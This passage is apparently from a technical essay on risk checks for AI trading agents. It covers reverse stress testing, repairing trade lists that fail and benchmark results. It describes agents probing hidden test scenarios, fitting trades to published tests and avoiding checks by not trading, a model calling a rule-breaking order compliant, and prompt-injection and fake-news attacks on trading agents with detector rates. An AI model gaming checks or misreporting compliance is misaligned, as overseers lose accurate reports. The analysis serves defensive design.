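| One-third of the way up | 1.53% | 3.91% | 22.59% |
| Two-thirds of the way up | 5.07% | 8.89% | 14.93% |

In the first row, a portfolio can do at least as well as the safest one in both crashes and still have almost 15 times its expected shortfall. It can do this by selling some shares short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Short positions make money in both crashes, which hides large risks elsewhere in the portfolio. Combining the VaR and stress limits worked better than using either alone, but still let substantial risk through.

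The size of the gap depends on the investor being free to hold anything from −50% to 150% of the portfolio in each asset. Without short selling, the limits worked better, but they still allowed substantial risk if the firm used only one kind of limit or the same fixed limit for every expected return. The figures also describe the worst portfolio that could pass, which a manager might never choose. Because 1% of 300 months is only three months, the search for that portfolio partly picked up chance results in very little data.

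Evidence from real banks is harder to interpret. International rules required large banks to use both VaR and stress tests, yet UBS lost 25.8bn Swiss francs on trading in 2008 and Royal Bank of Scotland lost £8.5bn. Alexander and colleagues see such losses as support for their argument. But the scenarios may have been too mild, in which case the banks might have lost as much without optimising against the tests.

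In late 2011, as Packham and Woebbeking recount, JPMorgan tried to reduce the risk of its "London Whale" portfolio without selling at a loss, but it made the portfolio larger, relying on similar credit indices to hedge each other. That can lower the measured risk while making the portfolio depend heavily on the indices continuing to move together, which they didn't.

### Working backwards from a loss

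The main response to this problem is reverse stress testing, which starts with a loss, such as 25%, and searches for the most plausible market move that would cause it. Each portfolio gets its own scenario, so an optimiser can't fit its trades to a fixed list of scenarios.

For a portfolio of plain shares and bonds, the search has an exact answer. Let w be the portfolio weights, C the covariance matrix of returns and L the loss. Plausibility is again the Mahalanobis distance. Among all the moves x that cause the loss, the most plausible, with the smallest distance, is

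x = −L × Cw ÷ (wᵀCw), at a distance of L ÷ √(wᵀCw).

The vector Cw contains each asset's covariance with the portfolio, and wᵀCw is the portfolio's variance. Dividing Cw by wᵀCw gives each asset's beta to the portfolio, which is how much the asset tends to move when the portfolio moves by 1%. The most plausible way to lose 25% is therefore for each asset to fall by 25% times its beta. The distance is the loss divided by the portfolio's volatility.

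After the technology purchase, the example fund has 65% in equities and 15% in Treasuries. For simplicity, we assume that corporate bonds don't move, that all equities move together, and that volatility is 20% for equities and 12% for Treasuries. At a correlation of −0.3, the covariance of equities and Treasuries is −0.3 × 0.20 × 0.12, or −0.0072. The covariance of equities with the portfolio is then 0.65 × 0.04 − 0.15 × 0.0072, or 0.02492, and the portfolio's variance is 0.01582. Equities therefore fall by 0.25 × 0.02492 ÷ 0.01582, or 39.4%.

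| Correlation | Equities | Treasuries | Portfolio volatility | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −39.4% | +4.0% | 12.6% | 1.99 |
| +0.3 | −36.3% | −9.2% | 13.6% | 1.83 |

If returns are normally distributed and average zero, the chance of losing at least 25% in a year is 2.3% in the first case and 3.4% in the second. The first scenario is close to Scenario A but has a much smaller gain on Treasuries. In the second scenario, shares and bonds fall together, as in Scenario B.

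For a simple portfolio, a limit on the distance is equivalent to a limit on volatility. Under the formula, requiring a distance of at least 2 for a 25% loss is the same as requiring a volatility of at most 12.5%. The scenario that comes with the distance is still useful because it shows the manager what to hedge.

The equivalence does not hold for portfolios with options. Traccucci and colleagues approximate the portfolio's gains and losses with a curve and search for the answer numerically, but there can be several answers. A fund that has sold both puts and calls on a share index could lose 25% in a crash or in a rally, and a program that stops at the first answer would report only one of these scenarios.

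### Why the search should start from the loss

A firm could instead fix the plausibility and find the worst loss, such as the largest loss among the most plausible 95% of market moves. Traccucci and colleagues also describe this version and warn that the result depends on the number of risk factors. For the fund above, with a correlation of −0.3 and normal returns, the worst loss is 31% with two factors. Adding eight factors that the fund has no exposure to would raise it to 54%.

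A combination of ten moves has more ways to be unusual than a combination of two, so the 95% region has to extend further in every direction to contain the same share of outcomes. If the firm starts from the loss, irrelevant factors don't change the scenario or its distance, but they do affect any probability the program calculates from that distance. For a scenario at a distance of 1.99, the share of outcomes at least as extreme is 14% with two factors and 95% with ten.

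### What the covariance matrix leaves out

Would a reverse stress test have caught the $7.5m purchase of corporate bonds? The answer depends on how those bonds behave in the covariance matrix. The table compares a calm market with a credit-stressed one, keeping the correlation between equities and Treasuries at −0.3:

| Corporate bonds in the covariance matrix | Distance of a 25% loss, before the list | After the list |
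|---|---|---|
| Calm: volatility 8%, correlation 0.4 with equities and 0.3 with Treasuries | 2.44 | 2.47 |
| Stressed: volatility 20%, correlation 0.7 with equities and −0.2 with Treasuries | 2.13 | 2.00 |

The list appears to make the fund slightly safer under the calm matrix, and the danger is visible only under the stressed one. A firm that estimated the matrix from quiet years would therefore miss the same risk twice. A 20% cap on corporate bonds is a much cruder check, but it would have caught the problem by blocking both of the lists described at the start of this section.

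The formula is more informative when w contains only the trades, because the rest of the portfolio can hide their effect. With the stressed matrix, the most plausible way for this list to cost the fund 2% is for equities to fall by 15%, Treasuries to rise by 6% and corporate bonds to fall by 30%. This is almost exactly the credit crisis missing from the scenario set, and its distance is only 1.6. Testing the list as well as the whole portfolio takes hardly any extra work.

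The covariance matrix is hard to estimate even without a crisis. With 500 days of returns on 2,000 securities, the ordinary estimate assigns zero variance to at least 1,501 independent combinations of securities. Firms use factor models and other corrections to avoid this, but some risks will still look too small, and an optimiser that minimises variance will take more of those risks. A reverse stress test that uses the same matrix would underestimate the same risks. The testing team should therefore use a different matrix from the optimiser's, and preferably several, including one estimated from crisis data.

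The usual formula also assumes an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution and some with fatter tails. Traccucci and colleagues consider two strategies that lose 10% and 20% in a year. About 12% of outcomes would be more extreme than these losses if returns were normal, and 32% if they had very fat tails. Within this family, the tails affect how plausible a scenario is but not the proportions in which assets move. A matrix also treats rises and falls alike, although shares tend to move together more in a crash than in a rally.

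### Stressing the correlations

A firm can test how much it relies on the correlations by changing them. Packham and Woebbeking use a formula whose βs set how far each difference between two securities lowers their correlation. They give the βs a probability distribution, then search for the most damaging correlations within a plausible distance of today's.

For a long-only portfolio, the danger is that correlations rise. One of their examples has equal amounts of 32 assets, each with a volatility of 25%, and an average correlation of 0.3. Their formula gives a portfolio volatility of 14.2%. If all the βs fall to zero, every correlation becomes 1 and the portfolio's volatility rises to 25%. If the βs double instead, which is an equally large change in the other direction, it falls only to 9.4%, so the rise is more than twice the fall.

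A hedged portfolio has the opposite problem, because its risk rises when the correlation between its long and short positions falls. Suppose a fund buys $100m of one bond index and sells short $100m of another, each with an annual volatility of 10%. The combined position has an annual volatility of $3.2m at a correlation of 0.95 and $6.3m at 0.80, although neither index has become riskier. In a crisis, volatilities usually rise too, so Packham and Woebbeking also stress correlations and volatilities together.

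### More than one way to lose 25%

A single most plausible scenario can give a false sense of precision. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, therefore collect all the scenarios that cause a breach and are almost as plausible as the best one. With d* as the smallest distance, a scenario at distance d belongs to the set if

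d² ≤ (d*)² + ε,

where the firm chooses ε. For normal returns, setting ε to 1 includes every scenario that is at least 61% as likely as the best one.

For the example fund after the technology purchase, at a correlation of −0.3, this set contains two very different ways to lose 25%. Equities could fall by 42% while Treasuries gain 16%, or fall by 37% while Treasuries lose 8%. The single best answer lies between these two and would make Treasuries seem hardly to matter. Because such a set contains infinitely many scenarios, Hurlin and colleagues reduce it to a short list that people can discuss. They also start the numerical search from many different points, so they are less likely to miss a different kind of crisis.

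Hurlin and colleagues designed the method for bank lending, and their example shows that defining the loss needs as much care as finding the scenario. The European Central Bank (ECB) announced a test for 2026 that would ask 110 banks which geopolitical events could reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. Hurlin and colleagues translate this into a threshold of 97% of the starting ratio. For a bank with a ratio of 15%, that is a fall of only 0.45 points, so the search would return far milder events than the ECB asked about.

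Another method, in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, starts from a shock to one asset and infers the most likely moves in the others. Despite the name, this is closer to filling in a partial scenario than to working back from a portfolio loss. One experiment assumed an 11% fall in European government bonds over 58 trading days, modelled on August to October 2022. Based on correlations in five years of data, the method returned median gains of 12% for European shares and 11% for US shares. The S&P 500 actually fell by about 6% over those three months.

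In the worst 5% of simulations, US shares lost at least 34%, compared with 13% without the shock. A pre-trade check that used only the median would have missed this risk and treated shares as a hedge for bonds.

The paper proposes estimating the covariance matrix from only the 5% of days closest to the stress scenario. In five years of data, that is about 63 days, which may be enough for five indices but not for 2,000 securities. The method is also somewhat circular, because the scenario used to select the days may itself come from the ordinary correlations. To stabilise the estimate, the method blends it with a matrix in which all correlations are zero, but this can weaken the connections the firm wanted to measure. For example, if both matrices have equal weight and the same variances, a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.3.

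### Scoring a scenario set

Reverse stress testing can also show which portfolios a fixed scenario set covers badly. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir, 2021) develops two scores for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and need reserves in case a member defaults. For each test portfolio, both scores compare the worst scenario in the set with the most plausible scenario that causes the same loss. One score is the likelihood of the first divided by the likelihood of the second. The other measures whether the two point in the same direction, with 1 meaning an exact match.

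In the simplified two-asset version of the example fund, with a correlation of −0.3, Scenario A scores 0.64 for likelihood and 0.97 for direction after the technology purchase. It covers that portfolio's main risk well, but it doesn't cover the corporate bond purchase at all, because that trade list on its own loses nothing in either Scenario A or B.

Cohort and colleagues tested the scores on 264 portfolios, each buying one euro-area government bond and selling another short. They used two yield curves, one for the safest euro-area governments and one for all euro-area governments. The original six scenarios moved both curves in the same direction, so they had little effect on a portfolio that bought a bond from one curve and sold a similar bond from the other. Adding four scenarios in which the curves moved in opposite directions raised the average likelihood score from 0.420 to 0.530 and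 the average direction score from 0.766 to 0.833. For one portfolio, the worst loss more than doubled, and the new scenario that caused it was about 19 times as likely as the one that caused the previous worst loss.

A low score is a good reason to add scenarios, but Cohort and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove the scenario set is adequate. The scores depend on the fitted distribution and the portfolios tested. A firm that trades on a model's suggestions could use the model's recent trade lists as test portfolios, since they show where the model tends to take risk.

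### Would secret scenarios help?

If an optimiser adapts to the scenarios it is given, a firm could withhold some or change them regularly. The tests would still miss just as many trades, but the optimiser could no longer target them.

However, an agent can easily work out a hidden scenario from the check's answers. If the check returns the loss in dollars, an agent could submit a list, then resubmit it with another $1m of corporate bonds bought with cash. If the loss rises by $0.3m, corporate bonds fall by 30% in the hidden scenario. Five lists would reveal the whole scenario for the example fund. A pass or fail result reveals less, but an agent that can try thousands of lists will still learn roughly where the boundary between them is, even if it is only trying to get its trades approved. Keeping the scenario hidden therefore requires limiting both the number of attempts and the detail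 in each answer.

It also causes problems for honest users. A manager can't plan to meet an unknown limit, and if the scenarios change, the same list may pass one day and fail the next. In banking, Zeng and Shapiro, in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, list the refusal to give banks the testing model among the reasons critics have called some stress tests too tough. The Federal Reserve has since become more open, at least in that it published in 2025 how it builds its market shock.

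A reasonable compromise is to publish the scenarios that can block a trade and reserve a few others for monitoring, much as machine-learning researchers keep test data out of training. Suppose that across a hundred successive trade lists, the fund's losses in the published scenarios stay flat while its loss in a reserved credit-crisis scenario climbs from 8% to 13%. The firm would then have good reason to suspect that the model is fitting its trades to the published scenarios. It could publish the credit-crisis scenario and reserve a new one.

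## What should the pipeline do with a list that fails?

The example list, which moves $15m from Treasuries into technology, fails one test because the resulting portfolio would lose 26.5% in Scenario A, and the limit is 25%. The manager's software can reject the list, send it back to the model with the reason, scale down every trade, or find the nearest portfolio that passes. The last two are repairs, meaning automatic changes that bring a failing list within the limits.

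### Reject it or send it back?

Rejecting the list is the easiest response to build and to explain afterwards. The fund keeps its current holdings, which lose at most 22.55% in either scenario. But the software has to reject the whole list. If it blocked only the technology purchase and let the Treasury sale through, the fund would end up with $20m in cash, a portfolio nobody proposed, even though it passes every check with a loss of 19.75% in scenario A.

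Doing nothing can also be the riskier choice. Suppose the fund is already over its technology limit, and a model's list sells some technology shares but also buys a forbidden share. Rejecting the whole list leaves the fund over its limit. An agent could also avoid rejection by never trading, so the rules in *LiveMACE* require agents to justify inactivity as a deliberate decision to preserve capital. Under the same rules, the system cancels all of an agent's orders and suspends its right to trade after a large enough loss within a day.

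If the pipeline sends the list back, the model can keep the purpose of the list and change the other trades. To add $15m of technology, for example, it can sell broad equities instead of Treasuries. The fund would then lose 18.25% in A and 24.5% in B, so the purchase passes at full size. Scaling and repair would not find this solution, because they stay close to the original trades and ignore the reason for them.

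The message to the model should contain numbers. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on 24 small investment tasks, three times each. Only 60% of GPT-5.5's answers and 53% of Opus 4.8's were valid under rules on cash, fees and minimum order sizes. Most of Opus 4.8's failures were answers that gave no amounts. Adding the rules in words made almost no difference (58% and 57%), but adding worked-out fee arithmetic raised the rates to 100% and 99%.

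The evidence is indirect because the models had this help before their first attempt, not after a rejection. Still, "26.5% in A against a limit of 25%, and each $1m moved from Treasuries to technology adds 0.6 points" is probably a more useful message than "stress limit breached". The extra detail also helps an agent that is searching for gaps in the tests, which is one reason to allow only two or three attempts.

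Another reason is that models are unreliable at this kind of correction. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) gave agents portfolios that broke a mandate and asked for trades to restore compliance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.44 without financial tools and 0.56 with written procedures and tested programs. When asked to build a portfolio under limits from scratch, they averaged 0.15 and 0.51. Some agents ran out of turns or submitted malformed answers, so financial errors don't explain all the lost points. But a pipeline that relied on a model for corrections would face those failures too, and it can call the solver itself instead.

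### Scaling down every trade

The software can calculate how much of the list fits within the limit:

multiplier = (limit − current loss) ÷ (proposed loss − current loss) = (25 − 17.5) ÷ (26.5 − 17.5) = 5/6.

The fund therefore buys $12.5m of technology instead of $15m, sells $12.5m of Treasuries, and would lose exactly 25% in scenario A. If there are several limits, the software does the same calculation for each and uses the smallest multiplier. This works whenever the fund starts within its limits and each measure changes in proportion to the trades.

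Scaling preserves the proportions of the list, which helps if the trades belong together, such as a purchase and its hedge. But it also shrinks trades that didn't contribute to the failure. If the list had also included a swap of $3m of one supermarket's shares for another's, scaling would cut that swap to $2.5m, even though the swap has no effect on the loss.

### Finding the nearest permitted portfolio

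Repair can instead change each holding by a different amount. The usual method is to choose the permitted portfolio that minimizes the sum of squared differences from the proposed weights.

The stress-loss limit fits this method well because the scenario fixes the return on each instrument. For Scenario A, the limit is

0.40 × broad equities + 0.45 × technology − 0.15 × Treasuries + 0.10 × corporate bonds ≤ 0.25.

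This constraint is linear because it only multiplies each weight by a fixed number. Minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints is a quadratic programme, which has a single best answer that standard solvers find quickly.

With one limit in the way, the answer even has a formula. Purchases must equal sales, so what matters is how far each holding's loss rate is from the average of the five, which is 16%. If d is that difference and the loss exceeds the limit by 1.5% of the fund, then

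change in weight = −0.015 × d ÷ (sum of all the d²).

For technology, d is 0.45 − 0.16, or 0.29, and the squares add up to 0.267. The formula cuts technology by 1.63 percentage points. Applied to every holding, it gives the last column below:

| | Proposed | Scaled to five sixths | Nearest permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad equities | $40m | $40m | $38.65m |
| Technology equities | $25m | $22.5m | $23.37m |
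| Treasuries | $15m | $17.5m | $16.74m |
| Corporate bonds | $15m | $15m | $15.34m |
| Cash | $5m | $5m | $5.90m |
| Loss in A | 26.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Loss in B | 23.0% | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Distance from the proposal | 0 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in the weights. The nearest portfolio is closer to the proposal than the scaled one by that measure, but reaching it requires selling $1.35m of broad equities and buying $0.34m of corporate bonds, and the model proposed neither trade. Squaring penalises large changes heavily, so the solver spreads the correction over all five holdings.

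Which portfolio is nearest therefore depends on how distance is measured. The table's "nearest" portfolio is $3.0m away from the model's proposed portfolio, while the scaled one is only $2.5m away. A solver that minimised the total dollar difference instead of the squared differences would choose the scaled list. Another option is to forbid trades that the model didn't propose and let each proposed trade shrink by its own amount, which would leave the supermarket swap unchanged.

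Both repairs leave the fund exactly at its limit. Scaling to a loss of 24% instead would leave room for price moves and reduce the technology purchase to $10.8m. The software must also rerun every check on the repaired list, including any scenarios reserved for monitoring, because a repair can move money into a risk that the published scenarios don't cover.

The technique comes from research on controlling machines. *OptLayer* (2017) replaced a neural network's proposed action with the closest one that satisfied all the safety constraints, and *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) used a one-limit formula like the one above for self-driving cars. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) points out that the corrected action is safe by construction but may not be a good one if the model learned its behaviour without the correction. The same weakness applies to funds, since a model's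 choice of technology over Treasuries doesn't indicate whether selling broad equities is a good idea.

### The BiasMix-Finance experiment

*BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja et al., 2026) tested this kind of repair on portfolios written by language models. The models divided a client's money among 16 exchange-traded funds, with different caps for each of three client profiles. For the conservative client, the caps were 6% for annual volatility, 0.20% for average fees, 25% for any one fund and 30% for any one sector. The sum of squared weights was also capped at 0.12, which required the model to use at least nine of the funds. The aggressive client's caps were roughly twice as high.

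Each prompt also contained one of eight biases, such as a strong preference for technology, excitement about energy shares or a habit of ignoring fees. Three models answered in three ways. They replied directly, criticised and revised their own draft, or produced five drafts from which the software took the one closest to compliance. Each combination of model and method faced the same 21 test cases. The table shows how many of the resulting drafts broke at least one cap before repair:

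| Model | Direct | Self-critique | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-5 nano | 17 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| All three | 81% | 67% | 54% |

The overall failure rate was 67.2%, with a range of 47.6% to 85.7%. Every draft for the conservative client failed, as did about half of the others. Taking the best of five drafts helped when the caps were loose, cutting the aggressive client's failure rate from 48% to 5%. For the conservative client, all five drafts failed in each of the 21 attempts. So asking a model for more drafts is a poor strategy when only a small range of portfolios is permitted.

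Repair then removed every violation. The median distance between the draft and repaired portfolios was 0.066, which Kukreja and colleagues take as a sign that repair usually preserves the model's intent. In their presentation, they also report correlations of 0.79 to 0.92 between sector weights before and after repair.

The median correction of 0.066 understates how much the failed drafts had to change, because it covers all 189 drafts, including the 62 that needed no repair and count as zero. About three-quarters of the drafts that failed needed a larger correction. For the conservative client, corrections were roughly 0.22 to 0.46. A correction of 0.46 means moving about a third of the portfolio if money only moves from one fund to another, and more if other funds are involved.

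The 100% success rate was also partly guaranteed, because a working solver will always return a compliant portfolio if one exists. The experiment confirms that the solver works, in about 0.06 seconds per portfolio, but it can't show that clients would be better off with the result. Kukreja and colleagues did not model returns, trading costs or taxes, or ask advisers or clients what they thought of the repaired portfolios.

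The failure rates are also weak evidence about real mandates or the best models. All three models were small or already old in 2026, and the researchers chose the caps themselves. One model put 100% of a conservative client's portfolio in a broad US bond fund. That breaks the 25% cap on any one fund, but such a fund holds thousands of bonds, and many advisers would consider it a cautious choice. The experiment also limited only volatility, not scenario losses, so it is at best indirect evidence about lists like the example.

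### Do newer models keep to their limits?

The results for stronger models depend on what they have to calculate. In *OpenPM*, five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made 90 portfolio proposals under caps of 10% per company and 20 companies in total. None broke either cap, although 24 had a holding at exactly 10%. The software also cut holdings in 37 of the 90 to meet a liquidity limit that the models couldn't see. Two weaker models accounted for 33 of those 37. All the proposals were for the same date, so the models may not stay within both caps in other markets.

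The most recent models make more mistakes when the rules apply to orders and change with the state of the account. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a simulated account for ten days, with rules such as a daily price band and a ban on reselling shares bought the same day. The software rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra's rejection rate rose from 3.2% to 14.6% when the prompt described an aggressive trader instead of a conservative one.

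GPT-6 Astra's average rejection rate is low in large part because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, which count as zero rejections. In sessions where it did trade, its average rejection rate was about 15%, slightly above Claude Fable's 13%. Some rules depended on account details missing from the prompt, but both models' rates stayed at a similar level when those details were supplied, though few sessions in that comparison were complete. The output of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model in the study, included the fact that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond its 10% price band, but the model still placed the order and described it as compliant.

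*PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) provides the closest evidence on loss limits. Ten models, mostly released in 2026, managed portfolios through replays of the Chinese market shock of 2015, the Covid-19 crash and the 2022 decline. The limits were on drawdown, the fall from a portfolio's highest value. In the rising market of 2024, every model stayed within its limit. In the crises, all ten broke the conservative client's limit at least once, though nine stayed within the balanced client's and all ten within the aggressive client's. Among the balanced portfolios, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest drawdown in 2024, at 6.6%, and the largest in the Covid-19 replay, at 22.2%. A model can therefore keep drawdowns small for a long time and still have large losses in a crisis.

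*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports on four agents that ran for months with a limit of five positions. They kept to the limit in 23 of 24 runs. In the remaining run, an agent held up to seven positions and stayed over the limit for 28 days. A hard block on the sixth position would have stopped the breach on the first day.

Training can lower the breach rate but has not brought it to zero. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* trained a trading model by trial and error, without a language model. With no rules in its training, the model broke the mandate on 96% to 98% of days. Deducting points for breaches lowered this to 33.4%, and building the rules into the training objective lowered it to 4.8%, or about 12 trading days a year. The fund would still need a check, but far fewer lists would reach the repair step.

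### When repair has no good answer

Sometimes no portfolio satisfies all the rules. The mandate in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* requires at least 40% in equities in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis. A firm that isn't sure which limit applies and tries to enforce both will find no permitted portfolio. Of the 144 optimisation problems Bek and colleagues prepared, the 48 hardest had no solution, because they combined tight limits with a ban on exposure to common market factors. A proper solver reports that no solution exists, and the pipeline then needs a response that someone chose in advance, such as keeping the current holdings and alerting the manager.

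Rounding to whole lots can also breach a limit. The nearest portfolio in the example requires 53,483 technology shares. If the shares trade only in lots of 100, rounding to the nearest lot gives 53,500, and paying for the extra shares from cash raises the loss in A to 25.002%, which is a breach. Rounding down fixes this case, but in a list of 200 trades with minimum and maximum limits, rounding one trade to satisfy one limit can break another.

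Limits on the number of holdings are even harder to handle. Suppose a fund may hold at most 20 companies and already holds 20. A list that sells all of one holding and buys a new company is fine, but scaling its trades to five sixths leaves the fund with part of the old holding as well as the new one, or 21 companies. The limit makes the problem non-convex, meaning that a mix of two permitted portfolios may not be permitted. Scaling and ordinary quadratic programmes both rely on convexity.

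The solution is a mixed-integer programme, which gives each possible trade an on/off variable, like the one for the 5/10/40 rule. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* uses one to enforce a minimum order size. If a broker charges $2.50 per order and the investor will accept losing at most 1% of an order to fees, each order must be either zero or at least $250. A similar rule for the example fund could remove the $0.34m corporate bond purchase as too small. *OpenPM* uses a quicker method that keeps the largest positions, cuts any that exceed their caps and scales the total. This guarantees compliance with simple caps but does not search for the nearest compliant portfolio.

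### Should a large correction mean rejection?

Repair can also make a nonsensical list look reasonable. Suppose a misplaced decimal point turns the $15m list into a $150m one, in a fund worth $100m. The multiplier becomes 7.5 ÷ 90, or one twelfth, and scaling returns the same $12.5m trade as before. Anyone who saw only the repaired list couldn't tell that the model had proposed selling five times as many Treasuries as the fund owns.

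A firm could catch this by rejecting any list that needs a large correction. Scaling removes one sixth of the $15m list but eleven twelfths of the $150m one, so a threshold of one quarter would accept the first and reject the second. Setting the threshold as a share of the list's size works better than setting a fixed amount, which would let the software completely reverse a small list.

The main argument against a threshold is that it would reject nearly every list under a tight mandate. In *BiasMix-Finance*, conservative clients might never have received a portfolio. But when a repair moves a third of the money, the caps and the solver largely determine what the portfolio holds, without any check on whether it is a good investment. A standard portfolio that a person has approved for cautious clients would be a better fallback. Kukreja and colleagues suggest telling the user when the limits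 have forced a large change. That makes sense when a person reviews each list, but nobody would see the warning if the agent runs unattended.

A small correction doesn't show that a list is sound. A list that buys the wrong technology company may need no correction at all. A threshold on correction size catches only mistakes large enough to hit a limit, so it can't replace a check on whether the trades match the model's stated reasons.

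Automatic repair seems justified for small overshoots like the one in the example, preferably by shrinking the proposed trades and not by adding new ones. For anything larger, the software should send the list back to the agent once or twice with the figures, then reject it if it still fails. After a repair, the software should store both the original and repaired lists and give the agent the corrected holdings. Otherwise the agent may plan its next trades as if the fund had bought $15m of technology.

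## Can someone steer the model into a harmful trade that passes the checks?

A trading agent bases its trades on information from other people and programs, such as news, social media posts, prices and the record of its own holdings. Someone who can alter this information can change the trades without access to the model or the account. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) recounts how hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136bn within three minutes.

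Text can mislead an agent by giving it an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection, or by making a false claim about the market that the agent treats as evidence. A tool, such as a price feed, can also return a wrong number. Wrong numbers are especially hard for pre-trade checks to catch, because the checks may use the same numbers.

### Why a check can agree with the model

Suppose someone alters the tool that reports the example fund's holdings, so that it lists the $10m of technology shares as cash. The agent then proposes to sell $25m of broad equities and buy $25m of technology. If the check gets its holdings from the same tool, it calculates the first column below:

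| After the trades | From the false record | In reality | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 25% | 35% | at most 25% |
| All equities | 40% | 50% | at most 65% |
| Cash | 15% | 5% | at least 2% |
| Loss in Scenario A | 14.25% | 18.75% | at most 25% |
| Loss in Scenario B | 22.5% | 25.8% | at most 25% |

The list passes every test but breaches two limits. The arithmetic is correct in both columns, so rerunning the check or proving the code correct would not reveal the breaches. The check needs a record of holdings from another source.

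In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) produced errors like this in a simulation. Two agents started with $5,000 each and traded about 100 US stocks using one month of historical prices, with no trading costs. The researchers altered the holdings that the agents saw, while a separate log recorded the true ones.

One agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, always saw a holding it could sell. It kept selling, and because the simulation allowed short selling, its positions grew to an average of more than six times its capital. It lost 61.02%, compared with a gain of 0.91% without the tampering.

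The tampering made the other agent always see a holding of zero in one stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%, but its largest holding also grew from an average of 26% of the portfolio to 44%. Anyone monitoring only profits would have thought the agent had improved. A cap on each position, calculated from the true log, would have stopped both agents.

In another test, Yan and colleagues gave an agent a false price for Microsoft, 61% below the previous one, and a similarly reduced price for Apple. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two apparent bargains. A check that used the same false prices would have valued the new holdings at less than half their actual value.

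### Can a filter recognise false news?

Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and compared its decisions on 15 US shares with and without planted text. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14% of its decisions, while fabricated news changed 62%. They explain that fabricated news changed more decisions because the agent's job is to act on news, while an order to abandon that job conflicts with it.

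A filter that checks only the text can't solve the problem of false news steering the model into a harmful trade. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested may be worded exactly like a true one, so a filter strict enough to block the false report would also block the true one.

Better models did not always resist the attacks better. On a set of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed 44% of its decisions and GPT-5, which reasons before answering, changed 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune when the researchers labelled the planted items as adversarial, but it changed 46% of its decisions when they put unlabelled items among the ordinary headlines. A test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

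Adding agents helped in one arrangement but not in another. When three analyst agents reported to a fourth, which combined their views for the trader, false text changed only 9% of decisions. When the three debated first, it changed 74%, almost the same as the 75% for a single agent. All three read the same news, so their agreement added no evidence.

Other tests found lower rates. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted content in a tenth of the articles or posts that a team of agents read. The team then made the decision the attacker wanted in 19% to 30% of the cases where it would otherwise have decided differently. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed 26.67% of a Bitcoin agent's decisions by slightly distorting real news, although they could also alter the agent's prompt. Giving the agent evidence from past prices reduced the effect.

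These percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed today, because none of the models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Wang and Saxena did not include genuine reports that contradicted the false ones. A changed decision also isn't necessarily expensive. The most effective attack by Na and colleagues changed 97% of decisions, but the median change made no difference to the final value of a $100,000 portfolio.

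The lack of source checks is better established. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an earlier review by Wang and Saxena, covers 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the designs both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

### FinVault: do agents keep to the rules under pressure?

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user could persuade or deceive financial agents into breaking rules. The researchers built 31 simulated workplaces in areas such as lending, insurance, payments and securities. Each had a database that the agent could change through its tools, so the researchers could judge an attack by both what the agent wrote and what it did, such as approving a loan above the limit.

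They defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory cases and attacked each with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. They also wrote 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms.

The average success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max, with eight other models in between. But a real attacker can try more than once. At least one of the eight techniques worked on 86% of the weaknesses with Qwen3-Max, 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 21% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest of the models tested.

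Yang and colleagues also tested three models designed to detect unsafe requests:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks. LLaMA Guard 4 did best, but it would still be hard to use because about 98% of its alarms would be false if one request in 100 were an attack. In 10,000 requests, it would catch 61 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 2,960 legitimate requests.

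In one scenario, the tool for sending money abroad had a setting that overrode the sanctions check, and the agent could use it. An attacker therefore only had to persuade the agent to ignore a match on the sanctions list. Without that setting, persuasion would have achieved nothing. The equivalent in a trading pipeline is a soft block that the agent can override by itself.

FinVault's attacks are user requests, and few of its scenarios involve trading, so it is better evidence of whether models follow rules under pressure than of how they handle false market data.

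### The missing half of an options trade

With options, a small change to an order can cause a much larger loss. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, describe a trader who sells a put option with a $100 strike price and buys another with a $95 strike. The trader receives a net $1 per share, and each contract covers 100 shares.

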